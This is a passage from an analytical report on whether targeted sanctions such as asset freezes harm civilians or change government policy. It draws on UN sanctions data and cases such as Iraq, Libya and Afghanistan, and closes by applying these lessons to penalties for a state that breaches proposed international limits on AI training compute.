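Iran raises the opposite doubt. Majdzadeh (2026), who co-wrote the letter, observed in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* that Iran's life expectancy shows no clear break matching the major changes in sanctions, despite one of the longest and heaviest sanctions programmes anywhere. A 20-year study of 28 Iranian indicators did find repeated problems with the supply and cost of medicines and with continuity of treatment. Majdzadeh attributes this pattern to families and the health system absorbing much of the shock before it could show up in deaths. That is plausible, and rationing may have had a similar effect in Iraq, but the Iranian record would look much the same if sanctions killed fewer people there than the average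 implies.

Ruth Gibson and Gary Darmstadt, who wrote a commentary accompanying the study, asked researchers to investigate how sanctions affect the local population, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Academics Can Aid Sanctions Design To Minimize Humanitarian Impact*. Until researchers do this, the death toll is a reason for caution about sanctions in general but offers little guidance on which kind to choose.

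### Repression

Sanctions can also hurt people without making them poorer. In *The human rights effect of economic sanctions*, Peksen reports evidence that governments under sanctions become more repressive.

Lucena and Apolinário tested whether targeted sanctions avoid the harm to human rights that earlier research had found under conventional sanctions. Using the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's data on UN targeted sanctions on African countries between 1992 and 2008, they looked at torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and killings by the state. Protection from these abuses was 1.74 times more likely to worsen under targeted sanctions than under none. They found no statistically significant difference between this harm and the harm reported in the earlier research.

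They argue that sanctions on a leader make him look weak, his opponents see a chance to protest, and he cracks down. Because this process does not involve the economy, even an asset freeze that cost nobody else any money could set it off.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. The Council sanctions countries in conflict, where rights may be getting worse anyway, and the data leave out targeted sanctions that the United States or the EU imposed on their own. The result for torture was not statistically significant, which Lucena and Apolinário attribute to torture already being common. Finding no difference between the two kinds of sanction in a few dozen country-years also doesn't prove that they are equally harmful. Still, nothing in the results suggests that targeting protected people from their own governments.

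### How a narrow measure spreads

A freeze can affect a whole country if it names a central bank.

Importers pay foreign suppliers in dollars or euros, which they buy from commercial banks. When those banks run short, they can turn to the central bank, which keeps much of its foreign currency in accounts abroad. If foreign governments freeze those accounts, dollars become scarce and the local currency falls. Suppose a tonne of wheat costs $300. If the dollar rises from 10 units of local money to 15, the price of that wheat rises from 3,000 to 4,500, and bread becomes more expensive for people the sanctions did not target.

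After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in the United States. Washington had long imposed sanctions on the Taliban as an armed group, and once the group became the government, those sanctions affected about 40 million people. Afghan banks ran short of cash and limited withdrawals. Foreign aid, which had paid for most public spending, stopped at about the same time, so the freeze was only one cause of the economic collapse.

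Russia withstood a much larger freeze in 2022, when Western governments blocked access to about half of its central bank's reserves, roughly $300 billion. The rouble plunged but recovered within a few months because Russia restricted the movement of money and kept selling oil and gas. How much a central bank freeze hurts the public depends heavily on whether the country can still earn foreign currency, which is why the poorer country suffered more even though its freeze was smaller.

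Sanctioning a country's main exporter works in much the same way. In 2019, the United States sanctioned Venezuela's state oil company, a single firm that earned nearly all of the country's export income. Millar and Tilahun (2026), in *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion*, argue that such measures affect entire economies "even when nominally directed at a targeted list".

Narrow trade measures can also destroy livelihoods. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a review of the evidence, describes a study of American sanctions that targeted guerrillas in Congo through the mines they controlled. The researchers compared families near the affected mines with others, before and after the sanctions, and concluded that infant mortality rose because people lost income from mining.

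Banks extend the effect of sanctions when they refuse lawful business. Suppose a bank would earn $200 on a payment but sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that the payment breaks the rules and brings a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $1,000, so the bank refuses, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 such payments are legal. Millar and Tilahun report that shipping companies withdraw for the same reason.

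### Gordon's objection and Lopez's answer

In *Smart Sanctions Revisited* (2011), an article in the Carnegie Council's journal, the philosopher Joy Gordon argued that asset freezes are often not targeted in effect and that every other type of targeted sanction also has serious difficulties. Gordon argued that refinement might resolve some of these difficulties, but that others come from fundamental conflicts.

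Asset freezes involve a conflict between pressuring a government and sparing the public, which better sanctions lists and software do not resolve. Losing the state's own income would hurt a government most, but that income also pays for hospitals and imported food. Those imposing sanctions can freeze a minister's private $50 million and spare the public, or freeze the central bank's billions and put the government under real strain.

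George Lopez, who had written the 2001 review with Cortright, replied in *In Defense of Smart Sanctions* (2012). He thought targeted sanctions had succeeded more than Gordon allowed, and that Gordon suffered from an "early '90s hangover", judging all later sanctions by those on Iraq, Yugoslavia and Haiti.

Lopez has a point about sanctions that name only a few individuals. Nobody has shown that freezing the assets of the 14 people on the Central African Republic list made that country's public poorer. But the hangover from the Iraq embargo does not explain Afghanistan, where the harm came through a bank's reserves 31 years after that embargo began. Gordon's objection has become stronger since 2011 because governments have aimed financial sanctions at larger targets.

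Some supporters of targeted sanctions have moved towards this view. *Time to Recalibrate US Sanctions for Human Rights*, published by the Fourth Freedom Forum, an American group that has also published Cortright's and Lopez's work, makes a similar complaint. It argues that targeted sanctions were supposed to be a menu from which governments would choose a measure to fit the offence, but that Western leaders instead imposed them "in full combination", causing maximum economic pain and achieving little.

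### Humanitarian exceptions

The Security Council's main remedy has been an exception for aid, which it adopted in 2022 in resolution 2664. The exception was to last only two years for the ISIL and Al-Qaida list, where governments worried most about money reaching terrorists. In December 2024, resolution 2761 kept it in place for that list without a new end date.

In August 2026 Millar and Tilahun wrote that most UN and national sanctions now exempt humanitarian work, but that the exemptions are often cumbersome and insufficient. Where agencies still need licences, officials issue them slowly and cautiously, and political bargaining can interfere. An exemption also does not oblige a bank to handle the payment.

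Even an exemption that worked perfectly would protect aid but not the rest of the economy. It can let a charity ship flour to Kabul, but it does not give an Afghan shopkeeper the dollars to import flour or a teacher the wages to buy it. Participants at the 1998 London conference had made a similar point about embargoes.

Millar and Tilahun want a treaty that limits sanctions the way the laws of war limit attacks. Governments would have to distinguish the people responsible from everyone else, avoid measures that could bring down a whole economy, and accept independent assessments of the harm to civilians. Such assessments have a precedent, since a UN forecast of harm helped stop the flight ban on Sudan in 1997.

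International law forbids countermeasures that violate human rights, but states disagree about what that covers. Many states reject a reading that would protect all civilians from economic harm, because they rely on that harm to change the target's behaviour. According to Millar and Tilahun, a growing number of states treat any economic countermeasure as lawful if it is necessary to make the offending state comply.

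## Whether the pressure changed government policy

Governments that defend economic harm as necessary to make another state comply assume that sanctions can do this. Researchers have tested the assumption by grading past sanctions, and they report success rates from about 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Much of the difference comes from how they define success. The most detailed study of UN targeted sanctions found that they made targets change their behaviour about 10 percent of the time.

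### How researchers score a sanction

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, which carried out that study, explains in its database codebook that it first split each sanctions regime into *episodes*, because a regime can last for decades and its aims can change. A new episode usually begins when the Council passes a resolution that changes the type of sanctions, the targets, the purpose or the level of enforcement. The sanctions on Libya from 1992 to 2003, for example, make up three episodes.

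Researchers then read the resolutions to work out what the Council wanted, and grade the outcome of each episode from 1 to 5. When the aim was to coerce, the grades mean roughly this:

- 1: the target ignored the Council;
- 2: it agreed to talk, perhaps only to gain time;
- 3: it made significant concessions;
- 4: it met most of the demands;
- 5: it met all the main demands.

Constraint and signalling each have their own scale. An episode scores 5 for constraint if the target's costs rose so much that it had to change its strategy. It scores 5 for signalling if the Council stated the norm clearly and the target ended up isolated.

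Finally, researchers grade how much the UN's sanctions contributed to the outcome, from 0 (they strengthened the target) to 5 (they mattered more than anything else). A 2 means that other measures mattered most, and a 3 means that sanctions reinforced the other measures. An episode is *effective* if the outcome scores 4 or 5 and the contribution at least 3. It is *mixed* if the outcome scores exactly 3 and the contribution at least 3. Everything else is *ineffective*. Applied to the imaginary defence minister, the rules work like this:

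| What the minister does | Outcome | Sanctions' contribution | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws all his troops, mainly because he lost a battle | 5 | 2 | Ineffective |
| Withdraws all his troops under pressure from mediators, backed by sanctions | 5 | 3 | Effective |
| Withdraws half his troops, largely because of sanctions | 3 | 4 | Mixed |
| Opens talks because of sanctions but leaves his troops in place | 2 | 4 | Ineffective |

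Sanctions can be rated ineffective even when the Council gets everything it wanted, and sanctions rated "effective" may only have helped something else to work. The contribution grade is the weakest part of the method because it requires judging what the target would have done without sanctions. The Consortium acknowledged in 2012 that databases like its own rest on thousands of "semi-subjective judgments".

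### One time in ten

The final results reported in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker and Hudáková, 2015) are well below the preliminary ones that the Targeted Sanctions Consortium published in 2012.

| Share of episodes rated effective | 2012 (56 episodes) | Final (63 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| At coercing | 13% | 10% |
| At constraining | 42% | 27% |
| At signalling | 43% | 27% |
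| Average of the three | 31% | 22% |

The final dataset's wider coverage of countries does not explain the whole drop, because adding weak cases can lower the percentage of effective ratings but not their number. That number fell from 52 to 38 while the number of episodes rose, so the researchers must also have downgraded or redrawn some of the earlier episodes. The order did not change, and UN targeted sanctions still constrained or signalled more than twice as often as they coerced.

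Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues (2018), in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)*, also give the average effectiveness rate as 22 percent. This average is a poor guide to whether sanctions change policy, because it counts sending a clear signal equally with changing behaviour, which is much harder. Attempts to coerce were ineffective in 80 percent of episodes and had mixed results in another 10 percent.

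Only five episodes succeeded at coercion:

- Libya handed over two men suspected of bombing an airliner.
- Eritrea stopped sending weapons to Al-Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia.
- Rebels in Sierra Leone let UN peacekeepers into territory they held.
- The warring parties in the Democratic Republic of the Congo went ahead with elections.
- Côte d'Ivoire held the election it had agreed to hold, in 2010.

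None of these targets had to give up power or a weapons programme. When President Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire lost that election and refused to leave, the sanctions did not change his mind. Losing access to the central bank's accounts seriously weakened his government, according to Biersteker and Hudáková, but removing him took French military help.

The 10 percent is not a success rate for asset freezes because, as in the 2001 review, the record does not separate their effect from that of other sanctions. Almost three-quarters of the episodes included sanctions on individuals, such as freezes and travel bans, but 87 percent included an arms embargo, and many added bans on diamonds or other goods. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report in *How and when do sanctions work?* that no single type of sanction worked on its own in the Consortium's data. Episodes that succeeded at any of the three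 purposes combined three or four types on average.

Freezes have their best record against terrorism. UN sanctions constrained their targets in two-thirds of the counter-terrorism episodes, and UN monitors reported that after 2001 Al-Qaida almost completely lost the ability to move money abroad through ordinary banks. The Council was not asking Al-Qaida to change its policy, so this success is weak evidence about whether freezes change government policy.

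The record is worst on nuclear weapons. None of the seven episodes aimed at Iran and North Korea was effective for any purpose, though the researchers rated several as mixed. The ratings stop in 2014, before the nuclear deal with Iran, and Biersteker and Hudáková note that many observers credited the promise of suspending sanctions with advancing the talks. Much of the pressure on Iran came from American and European measures, not from the UN. Share prices in Tehran show that Iran's elite stood to gain financially from a deal, but not that this is why Iran agreed to one.

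Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that sanctions on Iran and North Korea succeeded in another way, by deterring other governments from starting similar programmes. This is possible, but they name no government that sanctions deterred, and a country may have many other reasons not to start a nuclear programme.

### Other counts, from 5 percent to 55

The best-known estimate comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, who built the first large database of sanctions at what is now the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a think tank in Washington. They found that sanctions of all kinds, whoever imposed them, succeeded 34 percent of the time. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the same cases in 1997 and put the rate at about 5 percent. Drezner says the argument that followed produced "far more heat than light".

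In a later database by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev, targets made partial or total concessions in 30 percent of cases, and the two sides negotiated a settlement in another 25 percent. The success rate is therefore 55 percent if negotiated settlements count as successes and 30 percent if they don't.

In 2001, Cortright and colleagues used a lenient standard that counted partial compliance as success, and found five partial successes among fourteen UN cases. They pointed out that this rate, about 35 percent, matched the 34 percent of Hufbauer and his co-authors. Leaving out the five cases in which the Council had imposed only an arms embargo raised the rate to five in nine. The Consortium would usually grade partial compliance as mixed. Adding its mixed episodes to the effective ones doubles its coercion rate to 20 percent.

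The success rate also depends on whether each sanctions regime counts as one case or several. Libya counted as one case and one success in a 2001 tally. The Consortium's data divide the same regime into three episodes, and only the last succeeded in coercion, so Libya adds one success and two failures. Splitting regimes into episodes shows when a sanction began to work, but it lowers the success rate for any sanction that takes years to work.

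The cases differ in difficulty. The Security Council usually acts after diplomacy has failed and fighting has begun, and some of its targets are rebel armies or terrorist groups. Hufbauer and his co-authors also included sanctions that one government imposed on another in less desperate circumstances. A fair comparison of success rates has to account for this difference.

Assessments of whether sanctions worked can also depend on when they are made. Biersteker and Hudáková rated the sanctions on the Central African Republic ineffective for every purpose when the sanctions were less than a year old. In 2001, Cortright and colleagues saw little effect on the rebels in Sierra Leone, but Biersteker and Hudáková later credited the diamond ban with helping to bring about the rebels' ceasefire of November 2000, alongside British troops and mediation.

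UN sanctions also never operate alone. The Consortium tries to allow for this by grading how much sanctions contributed to each result, but researchers who use other methods may credit sanctions with results that military force achieved.

### Targeted sanctions against embargoes

The overall success rates cannot show whether targeted sanctions change policy more often than embargoes do. Biersteker and van Bergeijk conclude that targeted sanctions do not appear to be significantly less effective, comparing the Consortium's 22 percent success rate with 33 percent in the Peterson data. But the Peterson figure covers both comprehensive and targeted sanctions, and the Consortium's figure averages its rates for coercion, constraint and signalling. Its rate for coercion alone is 10 percent.

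The most direct comparison is still the 2001 tally, in which comprehensive sanctions did better than targeted ones. The Consortium's researchers also graded the embargoes on Yugoslavia and Haiti but left them out of their averages. Both cases are useful for comparison because the Council tried narrower measures before imposing each embargo.

The arms embargo imposed on Yugoslavia in September 1991 did not constrain the warring parties. In May 1992 the Council imposed comprehensive sanctions, which the researchers rated effective for all three purposes. Cortright and colleagues think these sanctions gave negotiators leverage over the government in Belgrade, which helped produce the Dayton agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995. NATO had bombed Bosnian Serb forces shortly before the agreement.

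In Haiti, by contrast, the narrower sanctions achieved more than the comprehensive embargo. In June 1993 the Council banned oil and arms sales to Haiti and froze the military government's assets. These measures brought the junta to negotiate, and the researchers rated their coercive effect as mixed. The Council suspended the sanctions in August and restored them in October. It imposed a comprehensive embargo in May 1994, but this had no coercive effect, and the junta left only when American troops were on their way.

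These sequences are not fair tests of either kind of sanction. The Council widens its sanctions when narrow ones have failed, so an embargo tends to face a more stubborn target. Embargoes also tend to come with more military pressure, which makes success more likely. Drezner notes that force played a part in all three cases of comprehensive sanctions. The UN's embargoes clearly succeeded in Yugoslavia, failed in Haiti and had a disputed result in Iraq. They coerced their targets at least as often as its targeted sanctions did, but three cases are too few to establish a difference.

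### Iraq: constrained but not coerced

When the Council imposed the embargo on Iraq, most policymakers expected a coup to remove Saddam Hussein before long, according to Drezner. The embargo cut Iraq's national income roughly in half, but Hussein stayed in power. Drezner observes that people had reason to doubt sanctions altogether if so much damage could not make a government give in.

In the 2001 review, Cortright and George Lopez credited the embargo with keeping Iraq's army weak and helping to win significant concessions in 1993 and 1994, when Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of its weapons industries and recognised its border with Kuwait. Drezner, who is more sceptical about sanctions, considers the embargo "quite effective" at denying Saddam Hussein the means to develop weapons of mass destruction. After the 2003 invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of such weapons.

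On the Consortium's scales, Iraq would probably score 2 or 3 for coercion and 4 or 5 for constraint. The constraint score would be high mainly because Iraq lost so much oil revenue. Drezner cites an estimate of $175 billion to $250 billion, and the government's $12.8 billion of illicit income equaled only 5 to 7 percent of that.

A freeze on Saddam Hussein's personal accounts would not have affected this state income. But other measures also constrained Iraq. Inspectors destroyed weapons and equipment during the 1990s, and the Council banned arms and screened goods that the army could use. Those controls could have continued without a general ban on trade. Whether they would have been enough depends on how much Iraq could have bought on the black market with its full oil income, and there is no other case from which to judge that.

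The sanctions may have failed to coerce Iraq because a target has a reason to comply only if it expects the sanctions to end afterwards. Saddam Hussein had little reason to expect relief in return for disarming, because the United States was determined to force him from power, more so than any other government involved.

### Libya: a narrow demand and an offer to stop

Libya is the clearest case in which UN targeted sanctions changed a government's policy. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Investigators blamed two Libyans, and in 1992 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions to make Libya surrender them. The sanctions eventually included bans on arms, flights and equipment for the oil industry, limits on diplomats, and a freeze on some of the government's assets. They did not stop Libya from selling oil.

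For years Libya refused to hand over the Lockerbie suspects. It also persuaded many African and Arab governments to oppose the sanctions, and their opposition threatened to make the sanctions unenforceable. As a compromise, the Security Council offered in resolution 1192 (1998) to suspend the sanctions once the suspects arrived in the Netherlands for trial before a Scottish court.

Libya handed over the two Lockerbie suspects on 5 April 1999, and the UN Security Council suspended its sanctions the same day. The Council kept the power to restore them until September 2003, by which time Libya had paid compensation and renounced terrorism. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium scored the outcome 4 out of 5 because Libya had not complied on the exact terms of the original resolutions.

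The demand was unusually easy to meet. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, could hand over the two suspects and stay in power, and everyone could see whether he had done so. The countries imposing the sanctions also compromised, partly because support for them was slipping. Cortright and colleagues thought the flight ban mattered more than many people assumed, because it had helped isolate Libya over several years.

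Libya is weaker evidence that freezing decision-makers' money works. The Council froze government funds rather than the accounts of named people, alongside several other measures. The case shows that a government can give in without losing its main income, but it doesn't show that personal losses persuaded its leaders.

### UNITA: sanctions that helped to defeat their target

UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement led by Jonas Savimbi, fought the government for decades. The UN Security Council banned supplies of arms and fuel to UNITA in September 1993, added travel, flight and diplomatic restrictions in 1997, and in June 1998 banned the trade in UNITA's diamonds and froze its leaders' assets.

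The Consortium rated the sanctions on UNITA as mixed at constraining the group until June 1998 and effective from then on, when they cut into the diamond income that paid for its war. It rated them ineffective throughout at coercing UNITA. Savimbi never accepted the Council's demands, and the war ended only after government soldiers killed him in February 2002. The Council lifted the last sanctions that December.

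Better enforcement helped. In 1999 Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the sanctions committee, visited governments and companies to urge them to comply. In March 2000 a panel of experts accused two serving heads of state of breaking the sanctions. According to Cortright and colleagues, the sanctions had been ineffective before these efforts.

The asset freeze on UNITA's leaders began at the same time as the diamond ban, so the ratings do not separate their effects. The diamond ban is the more likely cause, because UNITA's wealth came from diamonds mined in territory it controlled, and the Consortium found in 2012 that diamond bans were among the most effective UN measures. The fighting also weakened UNITA directly.

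### The conditions that recur

Researchers agree more about when sanctions work than about how often they work. The findings about when they work are mostly correlations, and some come from the Peterson data, which cover far more than UN sanctions.

A sender that trades little with the target has little trade to cut off. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that sanctions succeed almost half the time when trade between the two sides exceeds 10 percent of the target's national income, compared with a third of the time for all sanctions. The effect of an asset freeze similarly depends on how much money the target keeps within the sender's reach.

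About 40 percent of successful sanctions succeed in their first year, while more than 60 percent of failures last over three years. Targets adapt by finding new suppliers, and once growth resumes their leaders can say that the worst is over. This pattern is partly automatic, because sanctions usually end when they succeed and stay in place when they fail. Sanctions can still succeed after several years, as they did with Libya, which gave in after seven.

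Surprise also helps, since a target that expects sanctions can stockpile goods or move its money. But threats work better than sanctions themselves. Reports suggest that the threat of sanctions influenced Yemeni president Ali Abdullah Saleh's decision to step down in 2012 and South Sudanese president Salva Kiir's decision to sign a peace agreement in 2015. If the most persuadable targets give in to threats, governments will mostly end up imposing sanctions on the stubborn ones, which is another reason why the success rates of sanctions look low.

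All five of the Consortium's coercion successes involved a specific request, such as holding an election. A general demand, such as better respect for human rights, leaves the target unsure what would satisfy the Council. Sanctions & Security's *Key Research Findings*, which draws on research from 1992 to 2008, lists a clear and limited set of demands among the conditions for UN sanctions to succeed, along with an active committee chair who visits the region, as Fowler did.

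Sanctions are harder to evade when more countries take part, and a UN resolution gives them a legitimacy that a single government's measures lack. But diplomats may agree only on vague wording, which tempts targets to wait or to play the senders against one another. When states break the sanctions, senders usually respond by widening them to affect more of the target's population. Biersteker and van Bergeijk think senders should more often "deepen" the sanctions instead, by penalising those who help the target evade them. The UN Security Council did this to Liberia, which had been trading diamonds for the rebels in Sierra Leone.

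Sanctions succeed more often against democracies, where people who suffer can organise and vote. Authoritarian governments can shift the losses onto their opponents. Among them, monarchies and one-man dictatorships have tended to give way more often than military or single-party governments because they depend more on money from abroad. Saddam Hussein's Iraq was an exception. Leaders who fear they will be killed if they comply, or who are fighting for a religious or revolutionary cause, may accept almost any loss.

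Biersteker and van Bergeijk advise those imposing sanctions to focus on a ruler's key supporters and close family more than on the ruler himself. In the few cases where the Consortium found that sanctions had succeeded in coercion, such supporters were more likely to have been listed, and listed immediately. Listing close family, though, revives the dispute from the Bonn-Berlin meetings over whether to sanction relatives.

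Drezner doubts that officials can do much with findings like these. A government that followed them literally would threaten friendly democracies over minor matters, but the governments whose policies officials most want to change are ones like Iran's and North Korea's.

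## Penalizing a state that breaches limits on AI

No international agreement yet limits how powerful an AI system a state may build, so no state has faced a penalty for exceeding one. Any forecast of a penalty's effects is an inference from past sanctions and from American restrictions on AI chips, the nearest existing measure.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The call is not binding. That month *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argued that warnings from the heads of AI companies required urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally.

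The United States and China, where companies do most of the leading work on AI, have reached only general understandings. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Without a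 measurable limit, nobody can establish that a state has broken its promise.

AI companies have made promises too. In October the White House and some leading developers released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) considered a positive step that left questions open. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on capability limits and stay below them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) objects that voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them" and asks who would monitor and enforce them.

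Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, negotiators would probably have little time to design penalties and might copy whatever was already written.

### Penalties in the proposed agreements

Researchers have drafted several agreements to limit AI, most of which borrow from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The later proposals differ mainly in their penalties for violators.

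Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that each country regulate its own AI developers and that an international agency certify the regulations. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would then stop states without a certificate from importing advanced chips. Presumably a state that broke the rules would lose its certificate and could no longer import the chips. This penalty would be easier to start than sanctions, because exporters would already need proof of certification before shipping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses Belfield's proposal as its example of a treaty with inspectors, a kind of agreement that might be supported by checks built into the chips.

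The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. The draft agreement bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also bans large groups of chips outside monitored sites. The cut-off is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

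The draft deals with a suspected breach as follows.

1. A member state raises its concern with the suspected state, which must reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, can order an inspection if its members all agree. The suspected state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but it also has a say in who they are.
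3. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions".
4. Protective actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Except in emergencies, states should first try other measures, such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

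The draft lists both asset freezes and trade bans but gives no guidance on which to use or whose assets to freeze. This is a large gap, given the shift from comprehensive embargoes to targeted financial sanctions after Iraq.

A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large groups of chips before it left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements are hard to enforce. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite Security Council sanctions.

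Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on sabotage to deter the leading powers. They expect rivals to disrupt any state's bid for dominance in AI, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and would combine it with efforts to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors. If economic penalties are too weak or too slow, both this strategy and the MIRI draft fall back on attacking another country's computers.

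### A worked breach

Suppose a medium-sized state has joined an agreement that limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. With its government's approval, a national company secretly trains a model with ten times that much computation on 10,000 H100-class chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the chips cost a little over $300 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run passes the limit in under three days and finishes in 29. A whistleblower alerts the other member states on day ten.

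The table gives four possible responses. Its entries are inferences from Iraq, Iran, Russia and the recent American chip rule.

| Measure | Who pays | How fast it works | How the state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on officials' assets | Officials with money abroad | Days | Bringing money home before the run, or using relatives' names |
| Freeze on the developer or data-centre operator | The owners, then the treasury or the public | Days for foreign payments, though training can continue | State contracts, or a new company with an unlisted owner |
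| Ban on chips and rented computing | AI users across the country, chip makers and foreign data centres | Days to months for rented computing, and no immediate effect on chips already installed | Smuggling, front companies, or models that need fewer chips |
| General embargo | Most of the population, and trading partners | Months to years | Smuggling, or trade with states that do not take part |

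A freeze on officials' assets works best as a surprise, but the government that breaches the limits chooses the date, so its officials have months to move their money. The other member states could also prepare, following the advice of the Stockholm guidelines, by agreeing in advance which offices a freeze would cover and finding out where the people who hold them keep their money.

A visa ban might matter more to the company's engineers, many of whom would want to work or attend conferences abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a much smaller group is critical to the most advanced work. But engineers do not decide government policy, so punishing them raises the same objection as listing a minister's daughter. It would also conflict with another part of the MIRI draft, which offers asylum to people who report violations,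 because the ban could keep out an engineer who wants to report one.

Freezing the developer's assets would block its bank accounts, and the accompanying ban on providing economic resources would stop foreign companies from selling it chips, even at full price. It is less clear whether the ban would cover rented computing, since the EU lets an electricity company go on supplying a listed person. Freezing the data-centre operator's assets would be much less precise. If the developer used a tenth of the operator's capacity and hospitals, banks and universities used the rest, most of the disruption would fall on customers uninvolved in the breach.

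The government would also probably protect the developer. Russia's sanctioned strategic firms lost no measurable revenue after 2014, and a government willing to break an international agreement for a company's AI model would surely consider that company strategic. No government has faced this choice, but shielding one company would cost little compared with the $36 billion electricity contract that Russia gave Bank Rossiya the right to service.

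The best argument for cutting off chips instead of funds is that chips are harder to replace. A treasury can compensate a company for lost sales, but it can't create advanced chips if the country has no factory that makes them. The evidence from Russia is less encouraging. The import bans of 2022 reduced total imports of banned goods by about a quarter but did not reduce imports of critical weapons parts, and a state would give chips for a secret AI project the same priority as missile parts.

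A general embargo would be a poor way to make the project unaffordable. Under the 1990s embargo, Iraq collected about $6.4 billion in cash that no outsider controlled, roughly 20 times the price of the chips in this example. The public would go without a great deal before the government had to cancel the run.

### How much pressure it would take

The formula from the Iranian share-price study shows what happens when a state values the breach highly and its leaders hold little wealth abroad. The figures are invented, and amounts are in billions of dollars. The country's economy produces 1,000 a year. The elite values the breach at 100 (b) and, as in the earlier example, has an α of 5. It has only 4 in reachable assets abroad. A freeze costs the developer 10, but the government reimburses the developer by cutting public services. An embargo supplies the rest of the pressure, and a tenth of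 its cost falls on the elite (β = 0.1).

| Measure | Elite loses | Everyone else loses | Pressure on the elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on officials | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Freeze on the developer | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Embargo | 5 | 45 | 70 |
| **Total** | **9** | **55** | **100** |

With an embargo alone, the total cost would have to be 100 / 1.4, or about 71, of which the public would bear 64. Adding both freezes lowers the public's cost by only 9. The freeze on officials is by far the most efficient measure, since it supplies a fifth of the pressure at no cost to the public, but the officials have no more assets to freeze.

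This also assumes that the elite cares about the public's losses. If it did not, the freeze on the developer would add no pressure and the embargo would have to cost 160, or 16 percent of the economy.

Constraining the state lowers b, the value the elite places on the breach. Suppose the elite values the breach at 100 because it expects to train a series of larger models, and the first model alone is worth 30. If a chip ban makes the later models impossible, the breach is worth only 30. The two freezes already supply 30 in pressure, so no embargo is needed. If the first model were worth 80, an embargo would still have to supply the other 50. The example leaves out the direct effects of the chip ban, which would add some pressure and do some harm to other AI users.

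The UN's record supports the same conclusion, since its targeted sanctions constrained their targets more than twice as often as they coerced them. Most of those cases involved wars and armed groups, so they are a weak guide to AI. But constraint plausibly works more often because withholding something a project needs can hinder it even if its leaders don't change their minds.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

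Chip controls, though often called sanctions, resemble an arms embargo more than an asset freeze. They restrict goods and uses rather than the target's money, and they depend more on manufacturers, middlemen and neighbouring countries than on banks. Arms embargoes rarely change a target's behaviour, though they have become better at limiting supply. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day of the Shenzhen summit, shows how a chip embargo works, although it did not penalize a breach because no agreement existed.

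Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies could get round this by renting chips in other countries, because a company that sends its data to a data centre in Malaysia doesn't import the chips. A new rule was meant to stop this, according to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million units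 of total processing performance, a measure of chip power. That is about 750 H100s, at roughly 16,000 units each, far above the 16 in the MIRI draft.

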